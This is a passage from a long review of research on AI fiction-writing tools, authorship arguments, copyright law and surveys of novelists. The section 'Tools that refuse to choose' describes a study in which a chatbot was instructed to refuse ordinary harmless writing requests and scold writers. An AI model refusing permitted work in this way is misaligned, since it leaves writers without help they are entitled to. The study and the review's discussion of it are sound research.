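The second test did involve writers. Three of the 12 participants were professionals, and the others ranged from beginners to advanced writers. Each spent half an hour with the keyframing system and half an hour with a chatbot tool that had an outline and character sheets. They rated both on a seven-point scale:

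| Rating | Keyframing | Chatbot tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the tool | 6.42 | 5.33 | 0.047 |
| Transparency | 6.42 | 4.00 | 0.003 |
| Match with their goal | 6.58 | 5.75 | 0.072 |

The difference in control was barely statistically significant, and the difference in how well the tools met people's goals was not significant. The researchers describe the results as promising but preliminary. The comments help explain the ratings. A beginner said the chatbot tool kept "only one version of the persona", while a professional was pleased to see a passive character get "her backbone" in the third act. Several writers liked being able to check where a trait had appeared in the text.

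Writers at different levels also spent their time differently. Advanced writers spent almost half of it defining characters. Professionals spent 31 percent on the finished narrative, about twice the beginners' share. There were only three professionals, so the difference could easily be chance, but it is what one would expect of people who want the final say over the text.

The system is less suitable for writers who improvise, and it doesn't yet handle complicated non-chronological plots, such as those with a flashback in the second act. The study recorded the writers' impressions but did not count how often the text departed from their plans, so it is unclear how reliably GPT-4.1 followed the keyframes.

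### Diagrams that help and diagrams that get in the way

*SARD* describes a tool in which each character, action and relationship is a box on a canvas. The event "Ahmad humiliated John and Ben" takes four boxes, one for each character and one for the humiliation. The software turns the boxes into a prompt for GPT-4 to write a 3,000-word chapter. A few linked boxes can determine only a little of a chapter that long, which may be why participants felt that the text did not express what they had planned.

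The participants were five or six graduate students in English and creative writing (the stated total doesn't match the number of men and women), and they had a week to produce a story. They gave the tool an average usability score of 63.75 out of 100, below the 70 that usually counts as good. The boxes helped them picture the story at first, but one writer lost track of hers as she added characters and events. The researchers concluded that the canvas requires more mental effort than taking turns with an AI, although they didn't test the two side by side.

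Some participants found that changing the boxes and reordering the events did little to vary the story. They still liked the results, especially the vocabulary. One had started with a simple story and was surprised that the tool "took it to another level". A writer who wanted to keep the story simple might have called this a loss of control.

The researchers had hidden the prompts because an earlier study had found that people without AI expertise struggle to write good ones. Hiding them saved the students some work but made it harder to find out why a chapter had gone wrong.

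Masson and colleagues reduce the work differently, by starting with the writer's own text. Their editing software turns a draft into a graph of the characters, a map of the places and a timeline. If the writer moves a cat on the map from the barn to the lake, the software suggests changes to the text to match. Drawing a line between two characters adds an action between them, and deleting a character also removes that character's actions. A slider adjusts character traits, such as curiosity, on a scale of 1 to 10.

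In two user studies, the diagrams helped people plan large revisions and try out variations. *TombWriter* summarizes this work and reports that the diagrams mainly helped writers who already thought in diagrams, while others found them an extra burden. Some writers also worried that the AI would overwrite their voice. They would have preferred it to point out inconsistencies and let them do the rewriting.

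### Constella's diaries and TombWriter's beats

Constella helps writers explore relationships between characters without drafting any of the story. Park et al. first interviewed 14 writers and found that they often invent encounters outside the main plot to learn how characters relate to one another. The tool produces similar material by suggesting three new characters connected to an existing one, writing diary entries by several characters on the same subject, and having the characters comment on one another's entries. For example, two characters, Ruth and Anton, might both write about the last year of Ruth's mother's life, and the writer might learn what each is hiding by comparing their entries.

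Eleven writers used Constella for seven or eight days while developing a long story. They came to understand their characters' relationships better, paid more attention to minor characters, and felt in charge while using the tool. This is a good result for control, but Constella avoids the problem by leaving the hardest job to the writer, so someone who wants help turning an outline into scenes would still have to write every scene.

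TombWriter produces scenes one beat at a time. The writer describes the premise and the characters, then sets up the situation at the start of a scene. For each beat, the writer can let the model play the characters, nudge it towards a particular outcome, or write the beat by hand. In one example, two shoppers, Alice and Bob, fight over the last carton of milk. When the model plays the characters, the shy Bob lets go and slinks off, but when the writer asks for Bob to be uncharacteristically bold, he twists the carton out of Alice's hands.

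The model writes the prose only after the writer is satisfied with the beats. This would let the writer of the shop story stop the quarrel as soon as Ruth reached for her father's coat, before any later beat depended on the letter. Characters also remember earlier beats, so a character who becomes distrustful should stay that way until a later event changes that.

Five experienced writers used TombWriter for three days on stories of their own. *TombWriter* reports that they valued the tool for finding a structure, and several planned to use it only in the early stages. One felt "really in control up until the last step", when the prose appeared. Another found working beat by beat too restrictive and preferred to generate a lot of text and throw most of it away. Two others learned to keep the model closer to their intentions by giving it more instructions, one by writing more specific beats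 and the other by writing smaller ones.

All five said the story was theirs, but several felt that their voice had disappeared. The researchers treat voice mainly as a matter of prose, separate from the structure that the writer controls. But one writer felt their voice was lost because the characters did not speak or act "in ways that reflected how they behaved in my head", which suggests that voice and structure overlap. For example, a beat might say that Anton changes the subject when Ruth mentions her mother. Whether he does so tenderly or with contempt depends on the dialogue, which the model writes later, so the scene could follow the beat exactly and still not show the relationship the writer intended.

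The writers wanted to keep some surprises. One was happy for a mean character to come up with an unexpected insult, but did not want her to burst into tears. Two said that when they entered character traits, the model turned them into stereotypes. One of these two would have played with the stereotype and then subverted it, which is hard to express as a trait on a card.

### Sliders that did nothing

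Much of this evidence depends on asking people how much control they felt they had. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'* (Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor, 2025) showed that their answers can depend on what a tool looks like. Nine professional writers and nine non-professionals each spent 15 minutes with one of three versions of the same program. One was a chatbot, another had a single button with a sparkling quill, and the third had menus for tone and style and sliders for creativity and verbosity. Each version used GPT-3.5 to continue the text, and the third version's menus and sliders had no effect on the text it produced.

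Five of the six people who used the version with fake sliders saw the settings as an important means of control. One said she had more control over her work when she changed a setting, because she could improve what she liked and remove what she didn't. The sixth noticed that the sliders "didn't really seem to make much difference". The study was small and exploratory, and the sliders concerned style, so it doesn't show that people would fail to notice a missing plot event. But it means that high ratings for control are weak evidence that a tool does what its users ask.

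The keyframing study in particular has this problem. Its controls were real, because the writers' choices went into the prompts, but its questionnaire can't distinguish the effect of those choices from the reassurance of having more things to adjust. A researcher could separate the two by secretly leaving some keyframes out of the prompts, or by checking each finished story against its keyframes.

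The study's title comes from a novelist and playwright who compared AI writing to 1950s pancake mix. As he told it, people felt that just adding water was cheating, so the makers told them to add an egg as well. The mix didn't need the egg, but adding it made the pancakes feel homemade. Carrera and colleagues asked writers what made a text feel like their own. The professionals tended to say the words and style, while the others tended to say the ideas. A few people in both groups said effort. One poet would need to feel that he had "sweated it out" before claiming a text as his own.

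If most professionals tie ownership to wording, a tool could follow their plot exactly and the result would still not feel like theirs. However, these professionals came from literary fiction, where style matters a lot. Guo and colleagues interviewed a romance novelist, P2, who minded losing control over the plot but not over the sentences. Carrera and colleagues also found few differences between professionals and non-professionals overall and ended up analysing the two groups together.

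### Showing writers the AI's share

A tool can also affect how writers feel by showing them how much of the work is theirs. For *Plotania*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues first interviewed ten experienced fiction writers, six of whom published web serials. Nine wanted to keep control of the themes, story arcs, plot twists and voice, but were happy to hand over jobs such as transitions, polishing and consistency checks. One writer disliked planning tools because "they force a fixed logic chain" and preferred plain text that was easy to change. Another wrote romance, but the AI kept suggesting patriotic plots.

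Some of the writers wanted to see how much of a text was AI-generated, and nearly all wanted the AI to respond as a reader would. The researchers built a tool that displayed the AI's share of the work as a running percentage and provided simulated readers, such as a "Ruthless Reviewer" and an "Emotional Friend", who commented on the draft. Twenty hobbyist and emerging writers then tried the tool with both features, with each one alone, and with neither, writing a different part of a story in each 12-minute session.

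| Features | Sense of agency, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5.31 |
| AI's share only | 5.26 |
| Simulated readers only | 5.19 |
| Both | 5.44 |

Writers' sense of agency was 0.12 points lower with feedback from the simulated readers. Hu and colleagues conclude that the feedback reduced agency, but the differences between the four conditions were not statistically significant, and the researchers acknowledge that the study was far too small to detect effects of this size. The feedback more clearly made it harder to stay in the flow of writing, for which the average rating fell from 5.85 to 5.05 when the readers were present, perhaps because comments kept arriving during the 12-minute session. Still, 16 of the 20 participants preferred the version with both features.

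People used the AI an average of 3.0 times per session with neither feature and about 2.4 times when they could see its share. One said a high AI figure made them want to write more themselves. Another was annoyed that the display showed a larger share for the AI than for them, even though they had written 300 to 400 words of outline. By design, the software counted nearly all the text the AI added when expanding a passage as the AI's contribution. The writer thought the planning deserved more credit. Both positions are reasonable, since the outline set the main developments and the AI filled in how they happened.

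The percentage might therefore discourage people from using AI to expand their outlines, but it wouldn't help them get the scene they wanted. It also doesn't show which decisions the AI made, since an unrequested quarrel and a harmless description of the weather could add equally to the AI's share.

### When specifying a scene costs as much as writing it

All the tools that let writers decide more about a generated scene also require them to enter or check more. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely the model is to get a detail right without being told. Suppose it takes *s* minutes to specify a detail. If the writer leaves it open, the model gets it right with probability *p*, and a wrong guess takes *c* minutes to correct. Then it saves time to specify the detail only if

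s < (1 − p) × c

Suppose specifying a detail takes three minutes and correcting it takes ten. If the detail is conventional and the model gets it right 80 percent of the time, corrections take two minutes on average, so the writer should leave it open. If the detail is unusual and the model gets it right only 40 percent of the time, corrections take six minutes on average, so it is better to specify it. Specifying 15 unusual details for a scene would take 45 minutes. If the writer needs another ten minutes to read the draft and could have written the scene in an hour, the tool saves five minutes, assuming the model follows every instruction.

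These numbers are invented, but the general point doesn't depend on them. A tool saves less work the more a writer's plans differ from what the model would produce on its own, and writers with unusual plans are also the most likely to object to the model's choices.

The shop story has both kinds of scene. The quarrel is easy to request, because a model can produce something serviceable from "Ruth finds the letter and accuses her father." The silent version consists almost entirely of small actions, so the writer has to decide who serves the next customer, what Anton does with his hands after the lender leaves, and how Ruth shows that she has noticed. Once all of that is on the cards, the writer has already worked out most of the scene, and the model only has to connect the actions.

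That would still be useful to some writers. One writer Hu and colleagues interviewed said that filling in transitions "isn't joyful—it's painful". But a literary novelist who regards the sentences as the main part of the job would be handing over the wrong part.

None of the experiments compared how long a scene took to produce with and without the tool, so they can't show at what point using it stops saving time. Some writers seem to reach that point quickly, like the thriller writer who decided against learning to write exact beats and the playwright who found reviewing Fabula's versions slower than writing. Practice might have made the tools quicker to use, though.

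Designers can reduce the effort these controls require in several ways. Keyframing lets the model fill in a character's intermediate states, but this returns some decisions to the model. Masson and colleagues' editor creates the diagrams automatically, but only once there is a draft. Fabula's locks save writers from repeating decisions. A character card takes as long to fill in for a short story as for a 300-chapter serial, so detailed controls should suit serialists better than short-story writers, unless the characters change so often that the cards need constant updating.

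Better models would also help if they could predict what a particular writer wants, for example from that writer's earlier books. This would raise *p* in the formula, so the writer could leave more details open. Such prediction would work best for a writer whose next book resembled the last.

Some of the effort may be worth keeping. *TombWriter* argues that having to define characters and work through beats helps writers feel attached to the story and see it as their own. The poet who needed to sweat over a text would probably agree. But the study didn't compare the tool with an easier version, and one of the five writers was still reluctant to claim the finished story because it was so obviously AI-generated. The effort may also make such a tool harder to sell, since people usually buy writing software to save themselves work.

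Finer controls are least useful to writers who don't know what they want until they see it. One novelist in Carrera and colleagues' study described his process as improvisational. He kept asking for more text, hoping the AI would produce something he wanted "without me telegraphing my intentions outright". Cards and keyframes would be of little use to him because he would have to decide what he wanted before filling them in.

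## Whether authorship depends on making the detailed choices

Even a writer who uses cards, keyframes or beats leaves many details to the model. Whether that writer is the author of the finished story depends on what authorship requires, and experiments alone can't settle that question. The answer also affects ownership, because copyright normally belongs first to the author.

### Ted Chiang's argument

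The best-known case for tying authorship to detailed choices comes from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, in *Why A.I. Isn’t Going to Make Art* (2024). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Art results from making a great many choices. A 10,000-word story takes something like 10,000, because the writer chooses almost every word, consciously or not.
2. A 100-word prompt contains about 100 choices.
3. The program has to make the rest. It can average what other writers have chosen, which is bland, or imitate one writer, which is derivative.
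4. Small choices matter as much as large ones.
5. The result is therefore not interesting art, and the person who typed the prompt can't take credit for what the program filled in.

Without the fourth premise, the writer of the hardware shop story could reply that the theme and outline were the choices that mattered. Chiang thinks the artistry lies in how the large and small choices relate to each other. He doubts that a thriller would be as entertaining if every sentence were replaced with another of the same meaning. He also describes strangers who offer novelists a great idea in return for half the proceeds and seem to consider writing the book a nuisance. These examples are mostly about sentences, but the argument applies at least as well to plot events and character relationships. The outline allows Ruth and Anton either to quarrel or to stay silent, and those choices make very different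 stories.

Chiang's conclusion combines a claim about quality with a claim about credit. The claim about quality depends on how good the models are, and in 2024 he called their fiction "terrible". The claim about credit doesn't depend on that, because even if a better model invented a better quarrel between characters, the writer still wouldn't have invented it.

Chiang also argues that a language model isn't really using language, because it doesn't intend to communicate anything. The writers Lamb and colleagues surveyed made a similar point when they called AI text soulless. A writer who reads an AI-generated quarrel between characters and decides to keep it can still mean something by it, just as people mean the words on a shop-bought greeting card. But meaning a text is different from having written it. Chiang points out that people don't copy a card's words out in their own handwriting,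 because that would feel dishonest.

Chiang leaves open the possibility that prompting can amount to authorship. He imagines a program that needs 100,000 words of prompts to generate a different 100,000 words, and says its user could perhaps deserve to be called the author. His nearest real example is the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images to get the 20 in an exhibition. But Chiang doubts that companies want to sell such software, because the appeal of generative AI is that people get out far more than they put in.

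### Decisions per word

*The Dearth of the Author in AI-Supported Writing* (Kreminski, 2024) expresses a similar observation as a ratio of decisions to words. A 1,500-word text results from at least about 1,500 decisions. Grammar dictates some of the words, but the writer also has to decide on things like character, setting and tone. Until recently, nobody could make a text longer without deciding what to add, so the number of decisions rose with the length. A tool that expands a sentence into a story breaks this link, and the text then contains little of the author's intent for its length.

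The outline of the shop story has 26 words. If each word counts as one decision and the three scenes total 1,500 words, the writer made about one decision for every 58 words.

Kreminski uses the ratio to explain several complaints about AI writing. Different people's stories come out alike because the same tool makes most of the decisions for all of them. Onlookers call the output soulless because they mostly see the writing that took the least effort to produce. That criticism puzzles enthusiasts who discard dozens of versions before accepting one. Novices are more affected than experienced writers, who have learned to dislike cliché and often reject the tool's choices.

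Kreminski also expects people to feel less ownership as they delegate more decisions, citing Draxler and colleagues' postcard experiments among other work. Those experiments support the general idea but not a close relationship between delegation and ownership, because letting people edit an AI-written postcard did not measurably raise their sense of ownership.

Chiang sees a limit on what companies will sell, while Kreminski sees a design problem. Tools that produce questions, critiques or plot outlines leave the writer to turn them into a story, so the writer still has to make most of the decisions. Constella's diaries work this way. A very good tool might even create an "abundance of the author", in which the writer considers every word from more angles than they could alone.

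The ratio is flawed because it counts all decisions equally. A writer can transform the second scene by adding five words to the prompt, "they never discuss the debt," but can make hundreds of decisions replacing adjectives throughout the draft without changing the quarrel. A novelist who cares about what the characters do to each other could therefore have a high ratio and still be telling a story the model generated.

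### Selecting, prompting and sharing the work

The Common Reader, a literary newsletter, replies to Chiang that a model makes very different choices depending on the prompt, and that a writer can keep prompting. The writer can also choose among the results, and choosing is surely a creative act of some kind.

How much it contributes depends on the size of the pieces. A simple measure is the bit, the information in one yes-or-no answer. Picking one of *N* equally likely options supplies log₂ *N* bits:

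- One choice among 100 complete drafts: log₂ 100 ≈ 7 bits
- One choice among five versions of each of 100 beats: 100 × log₂ 5 ≈ 232 bits

A writer who selects beat by beat therefore decides far more than one who selects a whole draft, despite reading a twentieth as much text (five drafts' worth instead of 100). Both figures are upper limits, because a model's alternatives tend to resemble one another, as Thennal and Hatzel found. And if the model never offers a version in which Ruth and Anton keep silent, the writer can't get one by selecting.

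Revision has no such limit, since a writer can replace anything. Someone who rewrites a whole scene makes the same choices as any other novelist, and Chiang's argument gives no reason to deny them credit. But a writer can rewrite every sentence of the quarrel without asking whether the characters should quarrel at all, so revision meets Chiang's objection only for the parts of the story that the writer reconsiders.

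Pointing out that a writer may prompt thousands of times refutes the view that prompting can never be authorship, but Chiang has already given up that view. Google DeepMind later built Fabula, which has an editable story plan, and this casts some doubt on his prediction about companies. But he seems to have been right that many people don't want to work that hard, including the thriller writer who decided against learning to write exact beats.

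Writers who improvise show only that an author doesn't have to decide on the plot in advance. Boucher, a writer and painter who uses AI, goes further and says that when the work is going well, it hardly feels like choosing at all. Chiang allows for unconscious choices. That may be too broad a use of the word "choice", but improvising writers still come up with their own sentences.

Authors have always shared decisions with editors, co-writers and ghostwriters. Authorship therefore can't require making every choice, since hardly any published novel would meet that standard. But this shared work is a weaker argument for calling someone the author when they supply only an outline. If a celebrity gives a ghostwriter three lines and receives a book, the celebrity's name may go on the cover, but few people would say the celebrity wrote it.

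Some evidence suggests that people judge human and AI help alike. *What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026) cites an experiment by Formosa and colleagues in which people gave a writer less credit for authorship the more help the writer had received, and this did not depend entirely on whether the helper was a person or an AI. However, the credit that a story tool's user loses may go to nobody, whereas a ghostwriter gets the credit that a celebrity loses.

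Chiang's argument therefore holds against someone who types a short prompt or outline and claims to have written the story, but it doesn't show that an author must make most of the detailed choices personally. Many writers who use AI fall between these two cases, because they let the model propose events and then work on them. Counting the choices these writers make isn't enough to decide whether they are the authors.

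### Whether the writer's reasons keep shaping the work

In a paper published in September 2026, Yuxi Cao instead bases authorship on whether a person's judgments and reasons shaped the work as it developed, regardless of how many steps they carried out.

Cao adapts the idea of meaningful human control, which philosophers developed for weapons and other automated systems. It requires tracking, which means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons, and tracing, which means that an identifiable person understands what the system can do and can answer for the result. Cao argues that tracking needs revising for creative work because it assumes that people know their reasons beforehand, while artists often discover theirs as they work.

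The revised version, dynamic-reflexive tracking, has four conditions. Suppose the writer of the shop story receives the draft with the quarrel and, instead of deleting it, starts to think about it:

| Condition | What it requires | In the shop story |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons form over time | The writer's reasons can develop during the work | The quarrel makes the writer realise that Ruth is really angry with her mother |
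| Reflection | The writer weighs a new reason and accepts or rejects it | The writer decides that this anger belongs in the story |
| Effect | The reason changes how the work develops | The writer cuts the reconciliation and makes Ruth colder in the first scene |
| Redirection | The writer can refuse the tool's direction and begin one it didn't offer | The writer replaces the shouting with silence, and the tool keeps to it |

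By this test, the quarrel could become part of the writer's own story even though the model invented it. The test would exclude someone who kept the quarrel because deleting it was too much trouble. It also explains why hundreds of prompts may not be enough, since a person can keep clicking "regenerate" and only react to what the system offers.

Whether a writer can meet the redirection condition depends partly on the tool. The performer in the Fabula trials who tried to make a mother evil had a clear reason and acted on it, but the story did not change. The same person could meet Cao's standard with one tool and fail it with another, so whether a tool follows the writer's plan matters for authorship as well as convenience.

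Cao considers several objections to the test. It doesn't require artists to explain their judgments, which they often can't do. A feeling that "something is wrong here" counts if it consistently leads the writer to reject and revise things. Influence from an AI is acceptable as long as the writer can question and resist it, since nobody forms reasons in isolation. Where several people share the work, each can claim credit for the decisions that their own reasons shaped.

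People can also invent reasons afterwards and insist that they intended a lucky result. Cao's condition about effect addresses this by requiring that the work would have developed differently without the reason. This is sensible but hard to check from outside, and Cao presents the test as a guide for self-examination, not a measurement. One of its questions is whether another person who typed a similar prompt would get almost the same work, which is what the freestyle rapper in the Fabula trials worried about.

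Cao distinguishes handing over technical execution, which can be harmless, from handing over creative judgment. The distinction is clear enough for someone who has a picture in mind but can't draw. It is much less clear for novelists, because deciding how Anton changes the subject is both execution and judgment. Chiang would say that nearly all of it is judgment. Cao may be right about P7, the "strict director" with carpal tunnel syndrome who reworks generated drafts, while Chiang may be right about someone who accepts them unchanged.

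A harder case to classify is a writer who reads an AI draft of a quarrel closely, finds nothing to change and keeps it. If the writer would have rejected a different quarrel, their judgment affected the outcome, and Cao's test seems to allow calling that control. On Chiang's view, the writer chose the story but did not write any of it.

### Tools that refuse to choose

The bluntest way to stop a tool from making a writer's choices is to have it refuse requests. In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and Zhu (2026) showed 22 creative writers what this would be like, using a GPT-4o chatbot instructed to turn down ordinary, harmless requests.

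Each writer brought three requests from their own work in progress, one each for planning, drafting and reviewing. After seeing normal replies, they read at least 18 refusals. In every refusal, the chatbot argued that the request was inappropriate, explained what an AI lacks, and suggested three alternatives, such as visiting a new café. The researchers varied the tone and sometimes had the chatbot ask about the writer's motives before refusing. When one participant asked for outlines that would connect two paragraphs, the chatbot compared the request to asking a toaster to DJ a wedding in the humorous version and accused the writer of "narrative laziness" in the critical one.

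Some refusals did lead writers to rely on their own experiences and ideas. One participant, who had planned to tweak the AI's output, decided to look for real experiences that would make the writing more realistic. Another, who had wanted new ideas, decided to think harder about the ones they already had. Writers were more willing to accept refusals of creative requests than of requests to check facts or grammar, which suggests that many already thought they should make some choices themselves.

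Writers also differed on when refusals were unwelcome. One didn't want them at the beginning, when ideas were unclear and it would be easy to give up. Another disliked them once the ideas were clear, because by then they were only an interruption. The second writer resembles a novelist who has pictured the scene and wants help writing it.

Qin and colleagues recorded participants' reactions, but nobody finished a story under these conditions, so the study can't show whether refusals lead to work that is more the writer's own. The participants were aged 20 to 33 and called themselves creative writers, with between six months' and 23 years' experience. They also knew the refusals were coming. A professional with a deadline who met a refusal would probably switch to another chatbot.

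An AI tool that refuses tasks it classes as too creative to delegate protects the story but takes away the writer's power to decide where AI enters the work. Cao calls this power process autonomy and lists it as something creators need alongside control of the work itself. Qin and colleagues recommend letting writers customise when and how the AI refuses, which would resolve most of the conflict. A novelist could then have the tool correct spelling but never invent a plot event.

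### Where an outline becomes protected expression

Cao expressly offers no view on copyright, which courts and registration offices judge by their own tests. Copyright covers an author's expression of an idea but not the idea itself. In a novel, the expression includes more than the exact words, since otherwise anyone could paraphrase a whole book and sell it.

The American judge Learned Hand gave the classic account in 1930, in *Nichols v. Universal Pictures*. The case concerned a play and a film, each about a Jewish and an Irish family whose children marry and whose fathers quarrel and make peace. Hand reasoned that anyone can describe a story in more and more general terms by leaving out more incidents, until the description is only an idea, although he thought nobody could ever fix exactly where that happens. The film had taken only a general pattern from the play, so its makers won.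 Hand added that the less developed a character is, the less copyright can protect it.

Six years later, in *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures*, Hand reached the opposite result. A play and a film drew on the same real poisoning case, which anyone was free to use. Hand found infringement because the film also followed particular incidents the playwrights had invented, in much the same sequence.

A return, a debt and a payment are clearly on the unprotected side of Hand's line, so anyone could write another story from the shop outline. The detailed sequence of events in the silent version, from the lender's box of screws to closing time, is more likely to be protected. The law gives most weight to the middle levels of a story, which a three-line outline leaves to the model.

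### What the US Copyright Office concluded about prompts

The U.S. Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress, set out the official American position on AI in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025), after receiving more than 10,000 comments. It concluded that existing law is adequate, that only humans can be authors, and that with the technology then available, prompts alone don't give users enough control to count as authors of the output.

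The Office compared prompting with commissioning. In one case it cited, a charity commissioned a sculpture and gave the artist detailed suggestions and directions, but an appeals court considered these insufficient to make the charity a joint author. In another, a man gave detailed directions to a printer who was preparing a set of maps, and the court held that the man was the author because the printer had only carried out his design mechanically. A novelist who dictates to a typist is in the same position as the man with the maps, while one who hands over an outline is closer to the charity.

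To test a detailed prompt, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The image included the glasses and the pipe but left out the "highly detailed wood" in the prompt. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed or pose, so the system supplied them, and it also added a human hand holding the newspaper. The picture illustrates both of the writers' complaints, that tools don't follow instructions and that they fill in whatever the instructions leave open.

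Commenters to the Copyright Office disagreed about whether prompting can make someone an author. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag argued that a person should count as the author of an output if their instructions are detailed enough for it to reflect their original conception. An association of Christian publishers compared someone who keeps prompting to a painter who keeps dabbing at the canvas. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, thought it was more like spinning a roulette wheel until a good number comes up. The Copyright Office sided with the Guild, describing repeated prompting as "re-rolling" the dice and adding that copyright protects original expression, not hard work.

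Its position on other kinds of contribution is more favourable to writers:

| What the writer does | What copyright covers |
|---|---|
| Types a prompt, even a long one, or revises it many times | Possibly the prompt, but not the output |
| Picks one output from several | Nothing in the output |
| Supplies their own text, which remains recognisable in the output | The writer's own expression |
| Creatively selects and arranges generated passages | The selection and arrangement |
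| Creatively revises the output | The revisions |
| Brainstorms with AI, then writes the story without using its text | The whole story |

A beat-by-beat plan is difficult to place in this table because it is both a prompt and a piece of writing whose sequence of events may be recognisable in the finished scenes. The Office gives the example of an author who uploads a first-person story and has the software convert it to the third person, and it treats such material differently from a mere description of the desired result. If a detailed plan counts in the same way as the uploaded story, its writer could own the sequence of events without owning the generated sentences. That would be a strange copyright for a novel, but it follows fairly naturally from Hand's reasoning.

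By contrast, copyright probably doesn't cover events that the model invents if the writer keeps them exactly as generated, so a rival could freely reuse the letter in the coat and the quarrel. Someone registering such a book has to disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial and describe what the human author contributed. The Office had registered hundreds of works on this basis by early 2025. One was a comic book whose registration covered the human author's text and the arrangement of words and pictures, but not the generated images.

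The Office left open the possibility that technology could change its conclusion. Models have since become better at following instructions, which weakens the argument based on requested details that the output omits, such as the wood. This improvement does much less to weaken the argument based on gaps in the prompt, because even a model that followed every instruction would have to fill them.

### The cases of Thaler and Allen

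The report states an agency's view, and judges can disagree with it. They have settled the extreme case, in which no human contributed creatively. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler conceded this about a picture he tried to register with his AI system as the sole author. He lost in the trial court in 2023 and on appeal in 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Supreme Court Denies Review Thaler v Perlmutter* (2026). Munck Wilson's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* explains that the appeal decision left open how much a human must contribute.

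The court in *Allen v. Perlmutter* could answer whether authorship depends on making the detailed choices. Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The law firm Reed Smith (2025) reports that he told the Copyright Office he had entered revisions and prompts at least 624 times, and that he then edited the image. The Office refused to register it, and he sued in September 2024. According to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren’t Enough*, he argues that so many prompts easily meet the standard of originality and that Midjourney is a tool like a camera.

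The comparison goes back to an 1884 decision in which the Supreme Court allowed copyright in a photograph because the photographer had posed the sitter and arranged the costume and draperies. Allen needs the court to see his prompts as the same kind of arranging. The Copyright Office replies that Midjourney did the arranging. The Office filed its *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) in January, asking the court to rule in its favour without a trial. According to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*, the Office would require Allen to limit his claim to what he contributed himself.

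The case was still pending when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* appeared on 7 July 2026. Even a clear win for Allen might not help novelists much, because a ruling about a single image wouldn't establish how detailed a plot must be before its writer owns the scenes a model generates from it.

### The British rule on computer-generated works

British law can treat someone as the author of a work even if they did not make its detailed choices. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, if a computer generates a literary work that has no human author, the law treats whoever made the necessary arrangements for its creation as the author. Copyright in such a work lasts 50 years from the end of the year in which it was made, instead of the usual 70 years after the author's death.

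The writer of the shop story might therefore own all three scenes in Britain, including the quarrel, without having decided anything beyond the outline. But the company behind the tool could argue that it had made the arrangements. In a 2006 dispute over a video game, the High Court decided that the author of the on-screen images was the programmer who had devised the game, not the player who controlled what happened in it. A writer who types one line into a story tool could resemble that player. It is also unclear how a work with no human author can be original, since originality normally means reflecting the author's own creative choices.

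The rule was still in force at the end of 2025, but its future was uncertain because a government consultation opened in December 2024 included a proposal to abolish it.

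## What surveys, contracts and the book market show about writers' work

A writer who owns a story may still not be paid for it or hired again. Two 2025 surveys asked large numbers of writers how AI was affecting their work. Contracts, publishers' conduct and readers' choices also help show whether deciding what happens in a story protects a writer's income.

### The Cambridge survey of British novelists

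Collett's *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (2025) summarises research with novelists, literary agents and publishing staff across the UK. According to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, 258 published novelists and 74 people from the industry answered an anonymous survey between February and May 2025. Nine in ten of the novelists had traditional publishers, and the rest self-published. Collett also ran interviews, focus groups and a forum.

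Fifty-one percent of the novelists thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely. Thirty-nine percent said generative AI had already reduced their income, and 85 percent expected it to lower their future income.

Two of these figures are predictions, and the 39 percent is reliable only if novelists know why they lost money. A translator's client may explain why the work has stopped, but a novelist whose latest book sells badly can rarely be sure that AI was the cause. With 258 answers, the 51 percent has a margin of error of about six points either way, and novelists with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to take part.

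Novelists described losses that had little to do with control over plot. Some had to compete with AI-generated books, and some found books on Amazon under their names that they hadn't written. Others suspected that AI had written bad reviews of their work, because the reviews jumbled the characters' names. Many authors also depend on freelance copywriting or translation, and the University of Cambridge quotes Collett as saying that this work is rapidly drying up. That work matters because the median British author earned just £7,000 in 2022.

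Two-thirds of respondents rated romance authors "extremely threatened", and about 60 percent said the same of thriller and crime writers, while literary fiction seemed safest. This fits the idea that conventional plots are easier to replace, because a model's usual choices are closer to what the genre's readers expect. But the ratings are predictions by people in the trade, not sales data. In Guo and colleagues' interviews, all four novelists who relied on writing for income were using AI to work on romance.

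The survey also asked how novelists felt about using AI for particular tasks:

| Task | Novelists who felt "extremely negative" |
|---|---|
| Writing a whole novel | 97% |
| Writing short sections | 87% |
| Editing text | 43% |
| Finding facts or information | 30% |

Most novelists strongly disliked the idea of AI writing even a short section, though such a section contains few plot events and the writer could have settled them all beforehand. Finer controls over events and characters would therefore be unlikely to change many of their minds. Two-thirds of the novelists never used AI, and those who did mostly used it for tasks they considered uncreative, such as looking things up.

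### The Gotham Ghostwriters survey

*AI and the Writing Profession* (Bernoff, 2025) reports a larger survey of 1,190 writing professionals and 291 fiction authors. Bernoff's own business commissioned it jointly with Gotham Ghostwriters, an agency that finds ghostwriters for clients. In IBPA's *What's really happening with AI and writers*, an article for independent publishers, Bernoff calls the agency "my financial sponsor". A ghostwriting agency has a commercial interest in how its clients think writers are coping with AI, though the survey also produced plenty of unwelcome results.

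According to Publishers Weekly, 42 percent of the fiction authors used AI at least sometimes, compared with 61 percent of the other professionals. Their most common uses were brainstorming, searching and finding the right word, and only 11 percent used it to create publishable text. Brainstorming can still change a story a good deal, because a chatbot's idea can become a plot event even if the author writes every word.

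Among the fiction authors who used AI, 87 percent said it made them more productive and 60 percent said it improved their writing. All of those who didn't use it thought it unfair to train AI on their work, and more than 90 percent worried about factual errors, bland writing and the declining value of writing.

### Where control ranks among writers' worries

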